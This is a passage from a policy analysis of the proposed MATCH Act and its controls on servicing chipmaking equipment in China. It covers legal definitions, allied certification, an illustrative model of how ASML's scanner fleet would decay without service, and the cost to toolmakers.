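| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | Unclear |

The five-year expiry would end the government's duty to impose these controls, but the Commerce Department could probably keep many of them in place under its existing powers.

### What counts as servicing

The April bills and the June amendment define servicing the same way. The definition covers work on machines or components "whether in-person or remote", including installation, calibration, repair, testing and diagnosis. It also covers software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice.

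Current American rules often do not restrict advice on a single repair. Under the MATCH Act, a Dutch engineer would need a license even to explain an error message over the phone, because that would count as troubleshooting.

The words "process adjustments" extend the definition beyond machine maintenance. Toolmakers send application engineers to help a fab tune its exposure, deposition and etching settings, often when it is introducing a new kind of chip. A fab that lost only this help could keep making its current chips, but it would probably take longer to reach a new process node.

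The definition does not separate maintenance from upgrades. This did not matter under the April bills, which would have refused both. But officials deciding on individual licenses need to tell the two apart, and the June amendment gives them no test for doing so.

None of the three texts limits the definition to work by the machine's maker. The House versions require a license for "all servicing" of covered machines at covered fabs. Read literally, that includes repairs by the fab's own technicians. BIS could not enforce this inside a Chinese factory, and its regulations would presumably apply only to outside suppliers. The broad wording could still help BIS act against independent repair firms, such as those that reportedly fitted better stages to old ASML scanners, if those firms had business outside China.

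### Refusal or a license

The April bills would have required officials to refuse license applications to service machines at covered fabs. The June amendment kept the license requirement but no longer required officials to refuse. According to Faisal, negotiators made a similar change in December, so that a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

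A plain license requirement could serve any of the three aims of service controls. Officials could refuse every application, which would gradually stop the machines. They could approve repairs but refuse upgrades, which would come closer to a freeze. Or they could approve most work slowly and with conditions, which would mainly raise a fab's costs. A later administration could change the licensing policy without asking Congress.

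The June amendment is also ambiguous about servicing. Officials must certify each year that exports to key fabs face a presumption of denial. The next clause requires them to certify that applications for servicing "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that servicing also faces a presumption of denial, or only that the United States and its allies must treat service applications alike. If the first reading is right, the amendment softened the April bills much less than it appears to have.

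Even generous service licenses might achieve little, because the amendment restricts parts more tightly than labor. If an ally does not adopt the required controls, the United States must prohibit exports of every "applicable item" from that country to key fabs. The term includes foreign products with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology.

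ASML currently needs only a Dutch license to send a Dutch wafer stage that contains a small American sensor. The bill would make that stage an applicable item. American officials could then allow an ASML engineer to visit SMIC and diagnose a broken stage, but forbid ASML to send a new one.

### Covered fabs and machines

All three texts cover Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, as well as some companies regardless of what each fab makes. In the April bills, these companies include SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong. An SMIC plant making simple chips for household appliances would therefore lose foreign service along with the company's 7 nm lines.

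The June amendment no longer covers Huawei and Hua Hong by name, though it would cover any of their fabs that make advanced chips. It still covers facilities of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT that were "restricted" by American controls on January 1, 2026. It isn't clear whether "restricted" describes the company or the individual facility. If it describes the company, the amendment would cover all of SMIC's fabs, since the whole company is on the Entity List.

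The April bills also applied to companies that had a joint venture or joint development agreement with a covered company, including Chinese toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly evaluated etching machines from China's AMEC. If either had signed a development agreement with AMEC, its Chinese fabs could have lost their exemption under H.R. 8170. The June amendment has no such clause.

Each version of the bill exempts foreign-owned fabs that exist when it becomes law, which protects the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants from the new restrictions. A fab built later would not qualify, and an existing one would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company.

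The act's effect on ordinary Chinese fabs comes from a separate set of "countrywide controls". These apply to types of machine that China cannot yet make in quantity and to a comparable standard, which the June amendment calls chokepoint equipment. Under the most precise test, in S. 4281, China would count as able to make a type of machine only if its output met 75% of demand in the restricted countries and leading chipmakers elsewhere were at least as willing to use the Chinese machine as the market leader's.

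The April bills put all immersion DUV scanners in this group, and H.R. 8170 specifies that they belong there regardless of overlay. The bills would therefore cover the old NXT:1950i, which seems to fall outside the Dutch order. Countrywide controls include service, so ASML could not have maintained an immersion scanner at any Chinese-owned fab, even one making only car chips. Under the June amendment, ASML would need a license for such work. This is the act's largest extension of service controls, because the American rules of 2022 deliberately did not restrict most work at older fabs.

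### What happens if an ally does not act

The June amendment describes the procedure in the most detail. The dates below assume, for illustration, that the act became law on January 1, 2027.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 1 | American officials begin talks with allied governments |
| 90 | April 1 | Officials finish identifying chokepoint machines and key fabs |
| 120 | May 1 | Officials report to Congress on the talks and name the countries that have not acted |
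| 240 | August 29 | Officials certify that all allies have adopted the controls, or list those that have not |
| 300 | October 28 | Latest date for that decision if the Commerce Department grants an extension |

The decision would fall on May 31 if the period were the 150 days reported for the December bill. Under the June version, the Commerce Department may grant the extension only if an ally is already taking verifiable steps toward equivalent controls.

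If officials cannot certify every ally, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to machines, parts and service from abroad. It must also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties. But the amendment sets no date for the final regulations, so an administration that wanted to keep negotiating could delay them.

The House versions also make each ally's treatment depend on what the others do. If Japan adopted the controls and the Netherlands refused, officials could not give the certification, and service at key fabs would need an American license, even for a Japanese company repairing a Japanese machine. The United States could then lift the requirement for Japan. S. 4281 avoids this problem by judging each country separately.

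Under the bill's texts, allies could use controls that differ from American law if they have "the same practical effect". This helps the Netherlands because EU law does not let it write an export rule aimed only at China. The Dutch government could keep its current order on machines and special parts and refuse applications to export to China, but it would probably need a new rule to cover an engineer's labor.

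The certification clause in the June amendment has a gap on servicing. Officials must confirm that an ally has countrywide controls on chokepoint machines, and those controls by definition include service licenses. They must also confirm that the ally requires licenses for exports to key fabs, but this part of the clause does not mention service. Suppose the Dutch government required licenses for all work on immersion scanners in China but let ASML repair a dry scanner at SMIC without one, because dry scanners were not on the chokepoint list. American officials could still certify the Netherlands, although the amendment tells them to seek service licenses for all covered equipment at key fabs.

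The annual report to Congress might reveal this, since officials must certify in it that service at key fabs requires a license. But the first report is due after 180 days, two months before allies must act. Press accounts of the December bill do not show whether the negotiators closed the gap.

The United States would continue to monitor an ally's controls after certification. If the ally weakened them, including through how it handled licenses, American officials would have 60 days to reimpose U.S. controls. To assess the ally's licensing, they would need to know how it decides individual cases, but neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government publishes that information.

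### Stockpiling before the deadline

A Chinese fab could use the months of negotiation to buy spare parts, bring overhauls forward and have its technicians trained. Under the bills, before extending the deadline, officials must certify that more time serves national security even though China might stockpile equipment, and must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. These requirements do not apply to the original 150 or 240 days, and none of the bills freezes sales during the negotiations.

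The shorter the deadline, the faster a fab has to stockpile parts. Suppose it uses a part at a steady rate and wants a year's supply in storage when the controls begin. It would have to buy at about 3.4 times its normal rate with 150 days to prepare, or 2.2 times with 300 days. To build a stock that would last until the act expired after five years, it would have to buy at 12 times its normal rate with 150 days, or six times with 300.

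Suppliers would easily notice orders that large, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could refuse them where a part needs a license. Some parts also deteriorate in storage, and a fab cannot know exactly which ones will fail. But Baumgartner introduced his bill in April 2026, so even a 150-day deadline starting in January 2027 would give the fabs almost 14 months' warning.

A shorter deadline would give Dutch officials less time to consult parliament and change the law, making it more likely that the United States would have to act alone. The United States would then depend on a legal claim that allies already reject.

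### Authority over a Dutch engineer in China

Existing American export rules barely apply to a Dutch engineer who repairs a Dutch scanner in Wuhan without American parts, software or technical data. The MATCH Act proposes several ways to extend them.

The most direct way is through the machine. A modern scanner contains many chips, and BIS already presumes that almost any chip was made with some American technology. The act would therefore treat the scanner as an item that "can be made subject to" American rules and require a license to service it. This would go further than the existing rules on foreign-made goods, which apply when someone exports or transfers an item. The act could require a license even when an engineer only adjusts a scanner that has been in the same building for years.

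The June amendment also refers to General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to service or otherwise deal with an item under American jurisdiction if they know it is connected with a violation. The prohibition could apply to a scanner that a fab had moved to a restricted building without a required license, or to one containing a smuggled American laser chamber. It is harder to apply to a lawfully sold machine. If ASML delivered a scanner in 2019 with every required license, and the fab has neither moved nor altered it, there may be no violation for a service engineer to know about. The amendment directs the Commerce Department to clarify how the prohibition applies to servicing, but a clarification cannot make a past lawful sale a violation.

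The United States could avoid the argument about jurisdiction by letting Cymer supply ASML with light sources only if ASML stops servicing certain fabs. The texts expressly permit controls on the use of essential components. This is the government's strongest position, because it has undoubted authority over goods leaving California. Cutting off the supply would do great harm, though, because scanners at TSMC, Samsung and Intel need the same light sources.

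The American claim is therefore strong when the repair needs an American chamber, and more doubtful when a Dutch part contains one foreign chip made with American equipment. It is weakest when a Dutch engineer uses only experience and hand tools on a machine that was sold legally. Congress could still make that work an offense under American law. ASML has too much business in the United States to ignore such a law, though the Dutch government would not have to accept it as valid.

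### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

Allied governments defeated a similar American claim in 1982. European companies were supplying turbines and compressors for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, often with General Electric parts or designs. President Ronald Reagan restricted American exports for the project in December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms making the equipment under American licenses.

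France ordered Dresser France, an American company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to comply with the American ban. The United States responded by denying certain American goods to companies that shipped equipment. In September a court in The Hague found that international law did not support the American claim and ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned subsidiary, to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead.

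The Dutch ruling is an awkward precedent for the MATCH Act, especially since Sensor Nederland had an American owner and ASML does not. But the European governments were protecting contracts for equipment that their companies could largely deliver without further American help. Chipmaking machines, by contrast, need servicing for decades, and a Dutch court that ordered ASML to honor a maintenance contract could not make Cymer supply a laser chamber.

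A 1996 EU regulation, known as the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain listed American sanctions, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to the list. But when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left the country despite the statute, because they valued the American market more.

### The case for the act and the objections

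The sponsors argue that China is exploiting the differences between American and allied controls. SMIC's progress since 2022, while ASML has continued to service machines in China, gives them a good example. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) also calls on the United States to rally its partners to keep China from obtaining equipment that matters to its military plans.

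The argument gets some of its political support from concern about smuggled AI chips, which are a separate problem. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let large amounts of advanced American AI technology reach China. Smuggling is a reason to track chips, but it does not show that ASML should stop repairing machines in China. It is relevant to the MATCH Act mainly because tighter controls on finished chips would make China's own production more valuable.

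American toolmakers would also gain from equal treatment with their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The June amendment bars officials from using the deadline extension in a way that leaves companies from allied countries under looser rules.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" given existing rules, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His claim that the act is unnecessary is the weaker part of his objection, because existing rules have not kept SMIC at its old process node. He has a better case if the aim is only to slow China down.

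Jetten also argues that Europe must decide its own economic future. The sponsors can reply that the United States may set conditions on the use of its technology, and that a company can avoid those conditions by not using the technology. That reply works for American parts, but is much less convincing for Dutch labor on a Dutch machine.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The act does not offer the kind of consultation he meant, because allies must agree within 150 days or face American controls. It does begin with talks, though, and S. 4281 describes an agreement as the best and most lasting solution. The United States had also been asking its allies to limit service since at least early 2024, without securing a general ban.

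Japan has similar interests at stake. IO+ notes that the act could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The act is also hard to reconcile with Japan's position that its controls are not aimed at any particular country. But the "same practical effect" wording would let Japan, like the Netherlands, keep a neutral rule and apply it more strictly to China.

ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese machines, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Supporters can answer that China is already spending heavily on its toolmakers and will continue whatever ASML does. The House bills also try to slow those toolmakers by cutting off their foreign components. But a Chinese fab making ordinary chips may now prefer a proven foreign machine, and a ban on service would give it good reason to reconsider, since it could lose repairs several years after buying one.

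In July Beijing denounced the plan to put the act into the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The exemption for foreign-owned fabs addresses part of this objection because it protects the Korean plants that make much of the world's memory, but it doesn't help customers of Chinese-owned fabs that make older chips on immersion scanners. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports restricting technology exports to China, also said in early December that the act was too broad. Limiting the rule to fabs that make advanced chips would address much of that criticism.

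## ASML's machines in China: how long they would run without service

If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, most of its immersion scanners there would probably still be running a year later. But they would align layers less accurately, and fewer would be working each year. Some American supporters of a service ban expect much faster damage but have published almost no evidence for it. The supporters' forecast depends mainly on whether Chinese fabs could still get new laser chambers, which wear out within months.

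### How many machines there are

Press reports give two counts of ASML's machines in China, about 1,400 and about 343. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) attributes the larger count to Shen Bo, the president of ASML's Chinese business, who expected the company to have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in the country by the end of 2023. Metrology machines only measure wafers. The total also probably includes many old scanners that cannot make advanced chips, because ASML has been delivering to China since 1988. Shen did not say how many of the machines were immersion scanners.

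Figures like this are easy to misreport. Tom's Hardware corrected the headline of *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) after ASML explained that 600 was its planned yearly capacity for the whole world.

The smaller count, 343, covers only immersion scanners. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) brought it to the English-language press in October 2026. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) breaks it down into about 270 NXT:1980i scanners, 22 NXT:2050i, six NXT:2100i, and about 45 of the NXT:1970i and older models. Huxiu attributes the count to an unnamed report and cautions that the report added up imports from public data. Some of the 343 may therefore be idle or dismantled. The count could also include scanners at the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China, which the published texts of the MATCH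 Act would exempt.

Other estimates are roughly compatible with 343. Fedasiuk and Torres put the fleet at several hundred, and calculate that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If those were all immersion scanners, more than half the fleet is less than six years old. A young scanner has less wear in its stages and optics than one from 2012, so any forecast of decay should account for the fleet's age.

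### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The claim that China's "DUVi fleet" would "significantly degrade" in "just a year" without ASML's maintenance goes back to a December 2025 CNAS commentary by Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan. As evidence, they cited one unnamed expert, who said that ASML needs to maintain its tools about every six months. They gave no failure rates and did not define "degrade", which could mean that scanners stop, process fewer wafers or ruin more chips. Missing a six-monthly service does not necessarily cause any of these problems.

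Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. Three days later, TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) called the commentary a report and changed "significantly" to "sharply". ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* mentions unnamed experts who go much further and think the tools would be inoperable within a year, but its author doubts this and expects Chinese fabs to keep running.

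FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, gave a longer estimate in April 2026, saying that ending service and tightening sales could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". This forecast is also hard to test, because an obsolete scanner may still work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted instead that the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs, but he offered no figures either.

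The short life of the laser chamber is the best physical argument for the one-year estimate. A busy scanner wears out a chamber in roughly seven to eleven months, depending on the model. If Chinese fabs had no new chambers, nearly every scanner working at that pace would stop within about a year.

But advanced Chinese fabs have kept running despite the American restrictions on these chambers, so they must have another supply, perhaps from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The scanners would stop on this schedule only if a new ban cut off that supply too.

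### An illustrative model of decay

Nobody has published failure rates for ASML's scanners in China, so the rates below are invented. Suppose all 343 scanners work when service ends, and that each year 30% of those still running break down and need a part that can't be obtained. About 240 would still be running after one year and 168 after two.

Fabs could repair many of these machines with parts from others. If each retired scanner supplies enough parts to repair two more, only one of every three that fail is lost, and the yearly loss falls from 30% to 10%. The last column also assumes a stock of parts large enough to cover every failure in the first year.

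| Years without service | No salvage | Salvage | One-year parts stock, then salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 309 | 343 |
| 2 | 168 | 278 | 309 |
| 3 | 118 | 250 | 278 |
| 5 | 58 | 203 | 225 |

Salvaging parts from one scanner to repair others works only if different parts fail on different machines. ASML's immersion scanners have two wafer stages, so one with a ruined lens could in principle supply stages for two others that each need one. If every scanner needs a new laser chamber, stripping one helps very little because its own chamber is worn too. The scanners also belong to several companies, and SMIC would have little reason to give a good stage to CXMT unless the government ordered it to.

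Unused machines would be a better source of spare parts than used ones because their parts are not worn. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that China has hoarded enough ASML equipment for several years of expansion. A fab could take parts from a scanner it has not yet installed, but it would lose the production it had planned for that machine.

The table also leaves out overlay drift. In the earlier example of a chip needing 64 exposures, poor calibration reduced the number of usable chips by 28%. If a fleet lost 10% of its scanners and the rest were as poorly calibrated, its output of usable advanced chips would fall by about 35%, but a count of working machines would show only the 10% loss.

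The fabs would not have to spread the losses evenly, however. If, as before, an advanced wafer needs 64 immersion exposures and scanners achieve half their rated speed of 330 wafers an hour, making 20,000 such wafers a month would take about 11 scanners. The reported Chinese target of 100,000 would take about 54, fewer than the 58 left after five years in the harshest column. Even if the fabs really needed twice as many scanners, the fleet would be large enough for about three years.

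China could therefore keep making advanced chips for a long time by giving up production of ordinary ones. A fab would use its best scanners for the dozen or so layers that need the tightest overlay, and worn ones for coarser layers. This would be easiest within one building, because moving a scanner to another fab means taking it apart, reassembling it and qualifying it again, which is hard without ASML.

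The strategy would fail if overlay on the best scanners drifted beyond what the finest layers can tolerate, because extra machines with the same fault would not help. For Chinese engineers, calibrating a few dozen good scanners well may therefore matter more than keeping more of the 343 running.

### Engineers and repair firms

Many of the people who service ASML's machines in China would still be there if the company left. According to ChinaTalk, ASML hires field service engineers locally instead of sending them from the Netherlands, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. Fabs could recruit these engineers at higher pay. TMTPost reported that ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in mainland China by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018. That total includes researchers and office staff, so the number of service engineers is smaller.

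A former ASML engineer would know how to replace a stage or trace a common fault, but would lose access to the company's diagnostic software, parts warehouses and specialists for difficult problems. ChinaTalk notes that ASML sends engineers from abroad for some specialized maintenance. The fabs would probably first notice the loss of this support when a machine developed a fault that nobody in China had seen before.

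CNAS argues that China has few experts in high-end lithography, so a service ban would force it to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. This is one of the better arguments for a ban, because an engineer who spends a year keeping SMIC's scanners aligned cannot spend that year fixing the first Chinese immersion scanners. Some of the experience would carry over, though.

The independent firms that have upgraded older scanners get many of their parts from abroad. ChinaTalk describes unauthorized vendors as common in the chip industry, since a leaked design is enough for another company to start making a part. Such copying works best for brackets, seals and valves, and much less well for a sensor that has to locate a wafer to within a nanometer.

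AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that a team of about 100 recent graduates was reverse-engineering lithography components for China's EUV program and earned bonuses for successfully reassembling them. The same skills would help a repair firm, though reassembling a part is easier than making one.

### Light sources and optics

Laser chambers are the most urgent parts to replace, and ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese supplier. A suitable laser has to produce enough light and keep it within a narrow, stable range of wavelengths. The scanner's lens bends different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, so the image blurs if the laser's wavelength spreads or shifts. The energy of each pulse also has to be steady, or some lines will come out wider than others.

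There are no public figures for how long RSLaser's chambers last or how steady their light is in an ASML scanner. A fab might accept a laser that needed a new chamber twice as often, since the main drawbacks would be lost time and higher costs. A less stable laser would be a bigger problem for 7 nm chips, although it could still be used for coarser layers.

China might not need to develop its own laser if it can buy from Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier that can sell there as long as Japanese and American rules allow it. ChinaTalk notes that the MATCH Act is vague on whether laser suppliers could continue once ASML had to stop. If officials left that gap open, China could still get the most time-sensitive part of a scanner.

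Zeiss's lenses wear more slowly but are much harder to replace, because their elements have to work together as a precisely aligned set. According to AI Futures Project, many of China's component makers grew out of university and state research, so they lack Zeiss's long experience of commercial production. Tom's Hardware reports that even the new Chinese scanners rely on critical components from Japan. Since China cannot yet make all the parts for its own scanners, it is unlikely to make reliable copies of the most difficult parts to make in ASML's.

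### Chinese immersion scanners

China could also replace worn-out ASML scanners with its own. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had started production. The state-owned company was founded in August 2023 and is thought to have absorbed engineers from two earlier lithography companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

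A day after the Straits Times story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five scanners and that fabs were testing them. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

The Chinese scanner reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. But Tom's Hardware found no published throughput or overlay figures for it. Tom's Hardware also reported that a prototype from one of the earlier companies had been compared with the NXT:1950i, a model more than 15 years old. The first machines were meant for testing on production lines, so they would add little output in 2026.

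Forecasts for Chinese-made scanners differ partly because they concern different milestones. UBS analysts expect China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese scanners will be in large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips, and its estimates cluster around 2035.

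One of its methods matches the Chinese prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML brought out the NXT:1980Di eight years later, in 2015, and TSMC was using immersion scanners for 7 nm production by 2018. The same intervals would bring China to 7 nm between 2033 and 2036. China could go faster because it knows which designs worked for ASML, or slower because its suppliers and fabs have less experience.

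Even mediocre scanners would help in the meantime, because they could print 28 nm chips and free ASML machines for finer work. In the salvage version of the model, China loses about 34 scanners in the first year, so 20 new ones would replace more than half of them by number. Without salvage, China loses 103, and 20 new scanners would replace only about a fifth.

Nikon is the only company besides ASML that makes immersion scanners fit for mass production, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. Nikon would face the same American demands through Japan, so Chinese fabs could not count on it as a replacement.

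### What happened to Western airliners in Russia

Russian airlines faced a similar loss of support in 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, the European Union and the United States banned exports of aircraft parts to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing stopped providing parts and technical help. Russian airlines were flying more than 600 Airbus and Boeing jets at the time.

Russian airlines kept most of their Western-built jets flying despite sanctions. In August 2022 Reuters reported that Aeroflot was stripping grounded jets for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350. Reuters later found customs records of at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts reaching Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, often through intermediaries. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance. Passenger numbers on Russian airlines fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, partly because many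 countries closed their airspace to Russian planes, but recovered to about 112 million by 2024.

Safety appears to have suffered more than traffic. The German consultancy JACDEC counted roughly twice as many safety incidents at Russian carriers in 2023 as in 2022. Incident counts depend on what airlines report and what analysts include, and they don't show how many failures came from missing parts. Still, incidents roughly doubled while most of the fleet kept flying, which suggests that the number of working aircraft understates the decline.

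Russia's newest aircraft had the most trouble. By late 2024 about half of its 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were idle, mainly because of problems with their Pratt & Whitney engines, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Chinese fabs could have similar trouble with their newest scanners. They could strip a few of their 270 NXT:1980i machines for parts to keep the rest running, but they have only six NXT:2100i scanners, so stripping even one would remove a sixth of them.

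The Russian case supports the broad pattern in the salvage model, in which operators strip some machines for parts, buy other parts indirectly and accept worse performance. But it is a poor guide to how quickly ASML's machines would decline, because aircraft parts are much easier to find. Airlines worldwide fly well over 10,000 Boeing 737s and Airbus A320-family jets, and many independent companies repair them using standard manuals. ASML has only a few thousand lithography machines in use, of many different types, and it keeps much of its software and service knowledge to itself. A Russian airline could also fly a jet to another country for repair, whereas a fab would have to dismantle a scanner and ship it.

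Scanners also require more precision than jets. An error of a few nanometers makes no difference to a replacement landing-gear part, which has to be strong and fit properly, but the same error in a wafer stage can ruin a 7 nm chip. According to War on the Rocks, small deviations in position, temperature or vibration reduce yield in EUV scanners. Immersion scanners are also sensitive to such deviations, though less so. A makeshift repair that would keep a jet flying might therefore leave a scanner running but unable to make usable advanced chips.

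A fab can take more risks with repairs than an airline can, though, because an untested part that fails in a scanner ruins wafers and perhaps an expensive lens, while one that fails on an airliner can kill everyone aboard. Engineers can also try a repair on test wafers and use the scanner for coarser layers if the result is poor.

### Whether ASML would lose its influence

Fouquet also argues that a ban would destroy the influence ASML has through maintenance. According to Huxiu, he said Chinese fabs would have to build their own service capability and would keep it even if the policy later changed. *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026) reported on December 9, 2026, that ASML had publicly opposed the bill, fearing effects across the whole chip industry.

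The first part of his argument is plausible. Chinese fabs already use some independent engineers even though ASML still maintains their machines, so they would use more if it left. American controls have already shifted equipment sales towards Chinese firms. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools won many more orders after foreign competitors faced restrictions. Lithography has been an exception because fabs could still get ASML's scanners, which work better than Chinese ones. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. A service ban would give fabs more reason to take that risk.

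Some analysts see American action as a bigger danger to ASML than Chinese scanners, which they say threaten the company's dominance only if the United States steps in (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). A ban could change how quickly fabs adopt Chinese machines, even if China would pursue them anyway, as the ban's supporters argue.

Fouquet's claim about influence is weaker, because he cannot argue both that ASML has a lot of influence over Chinese fabs and that a ban would do them almost no harm. If other technicians could soon take over, the fabs do not depend much on ASML now, and its presence gives it little control over them. If they do depend on it, its departure would hurt them at least until they found a substitute. Fouquet can reasonably say that ASML has some influence today and would lose it over several years.

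ASML's presence in China did not stop SMIC from moving through three generations of 7 nm-class chips, or stop third-party engineers from upgrading old scanners. ASML appears to have little influence over what fabs do with their machines.

The information ASML's engineers gather about the machines on service visits is more valuable. There is no public evidence that ASML routinely passes it to governments, and Chinese customers might stop letting the engineers in if it did. Officials could require such reports as a condition of a service license. If officials banned service outright, they would have to estimate the fleet's condition from import records and finished chips.

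## The cost to equipment suppliers

A ban on servicing machines in China would cost the large toolmakers much less than losing new machine sales there. ASML probably earned about €1.3 billion from service and upgrades in China in 2024, less than 5% of its revenue. Estimates of what it could lose under the MATCH Act are several times higher because they also include lost sales of new scanners. American toolmakers lost most of their service work at advanced Chinese-owned fabs in 2022, yet two years later they were selling more in China than before.

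### What toolmakers earn from installed machines

A toolmaker can keep earning money from a machine it has sold by providing spare parts, maintenance contracts and upgrades. This income is steadier than machine sales, because a fab that has stopped expanding still has to maintain its machines. ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, down from 418 the year before, but its revenue from service and upgrades rose 26% to €8.2 billion. ASML's *Financial performance* attributes the increase to the growing installed base, heavier use of the machines by some customers and more upgrades of EUV scanners. Service and upgrades had a gross margin of 51%, close to the 53% on new machines.

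Some service work goes well beyond repairs. Before October 2022, toolmakers sometimes helped Chinese customers develop advanced manufacturing processes, according to industry sources cited in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The table gives figures from the companies' annual reports for fiscal 2025. Tokyo Electron's year ended in March 2025, KLA's and Lam's in June, Applied's in October and ASML's in December.

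| Company | Service revenue | Share of company revenue | China's share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €8.2 billion | 25% | 33% (machines only) |
| Applied Materials | $6.4 billion | 23% | 30% |
| Lam Research | $6.9 billion | 38% | 34% |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | 22% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | Over ¥500 billion | Just over a fifth | About 40% |

The companies define service differently. Lam's and Applied's service figures, for example, include sales of some older or refurbished machines, so they overstate what the two companies earn from maintenance.

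ASML earned about €1.3 billion from service and upgrades in China in 2024, a fifth of its service revenue worldwide. This estimate is its total revenue from China, €10.2 billion according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, minus its machine sales there. Those were about €8.9 billion, since China took 41% of ASML's machine sales according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. Applying that 41% to ASML's worldwide service revenue would overstate China's part at €2.7 billion, twice as much. China's share of service revenue is lower partly because it has no EUV scanners, which bring in a lot of service and upgrade income.

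That share has probably fallen since. ASML's service revenue reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 68% from a year earlier, and the company expected €3.7 billion in the fourth, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). That would bring the total for the year to about €12.3 billion. ASML had expected most of its 2026 service growth to come from EUV scanners and upgrades that raise output, and Dutch rules limit such upgrades in China.

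### American losses after October 2022

After the United States restricted sales and service at advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, the three largest American toolmakers gave investors estimates of the revenue they would lose. Applied Materials estimated up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 fiscal year, Lam $2–2.5 billion in calendar 2023, and KLA $600–900 million. These estimates covered new machines as well as service. They totaled as much as $5.9 billion, more than a third of the three companies' roughly $15 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2022.

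The suppliers' combined China revenue fell only slightly in fiscal 2023, then rose to about $21 billion in 2024 before falling to about $19 billion in 2025. The suppliers may still have lost the sales they predicted they would lose, since other Chinese customers were buying much more and could have offset the loss.

The House Select Committee on the CCP separated sales to the two groups of customers, counting a sale as restricted if the buyer was on one of three American lists at the time, including the Entity List. The three American companies' restricted sales fell by about $1 billion, or 56%, between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. This probably understates the sales they lost at the affected fabs. YMTC, for example, joined the Entity List only in December 2022, so most of its purchases that year did not count as restricted.

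Sales to other customers made up for Lam's loss. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that would be on the lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam redirected sales to newer fabs that had taken over the restricted ones' role. But new fabs buy most of their machines while they are being fitted out, so Lam could have seen a similar shift without seeking it.

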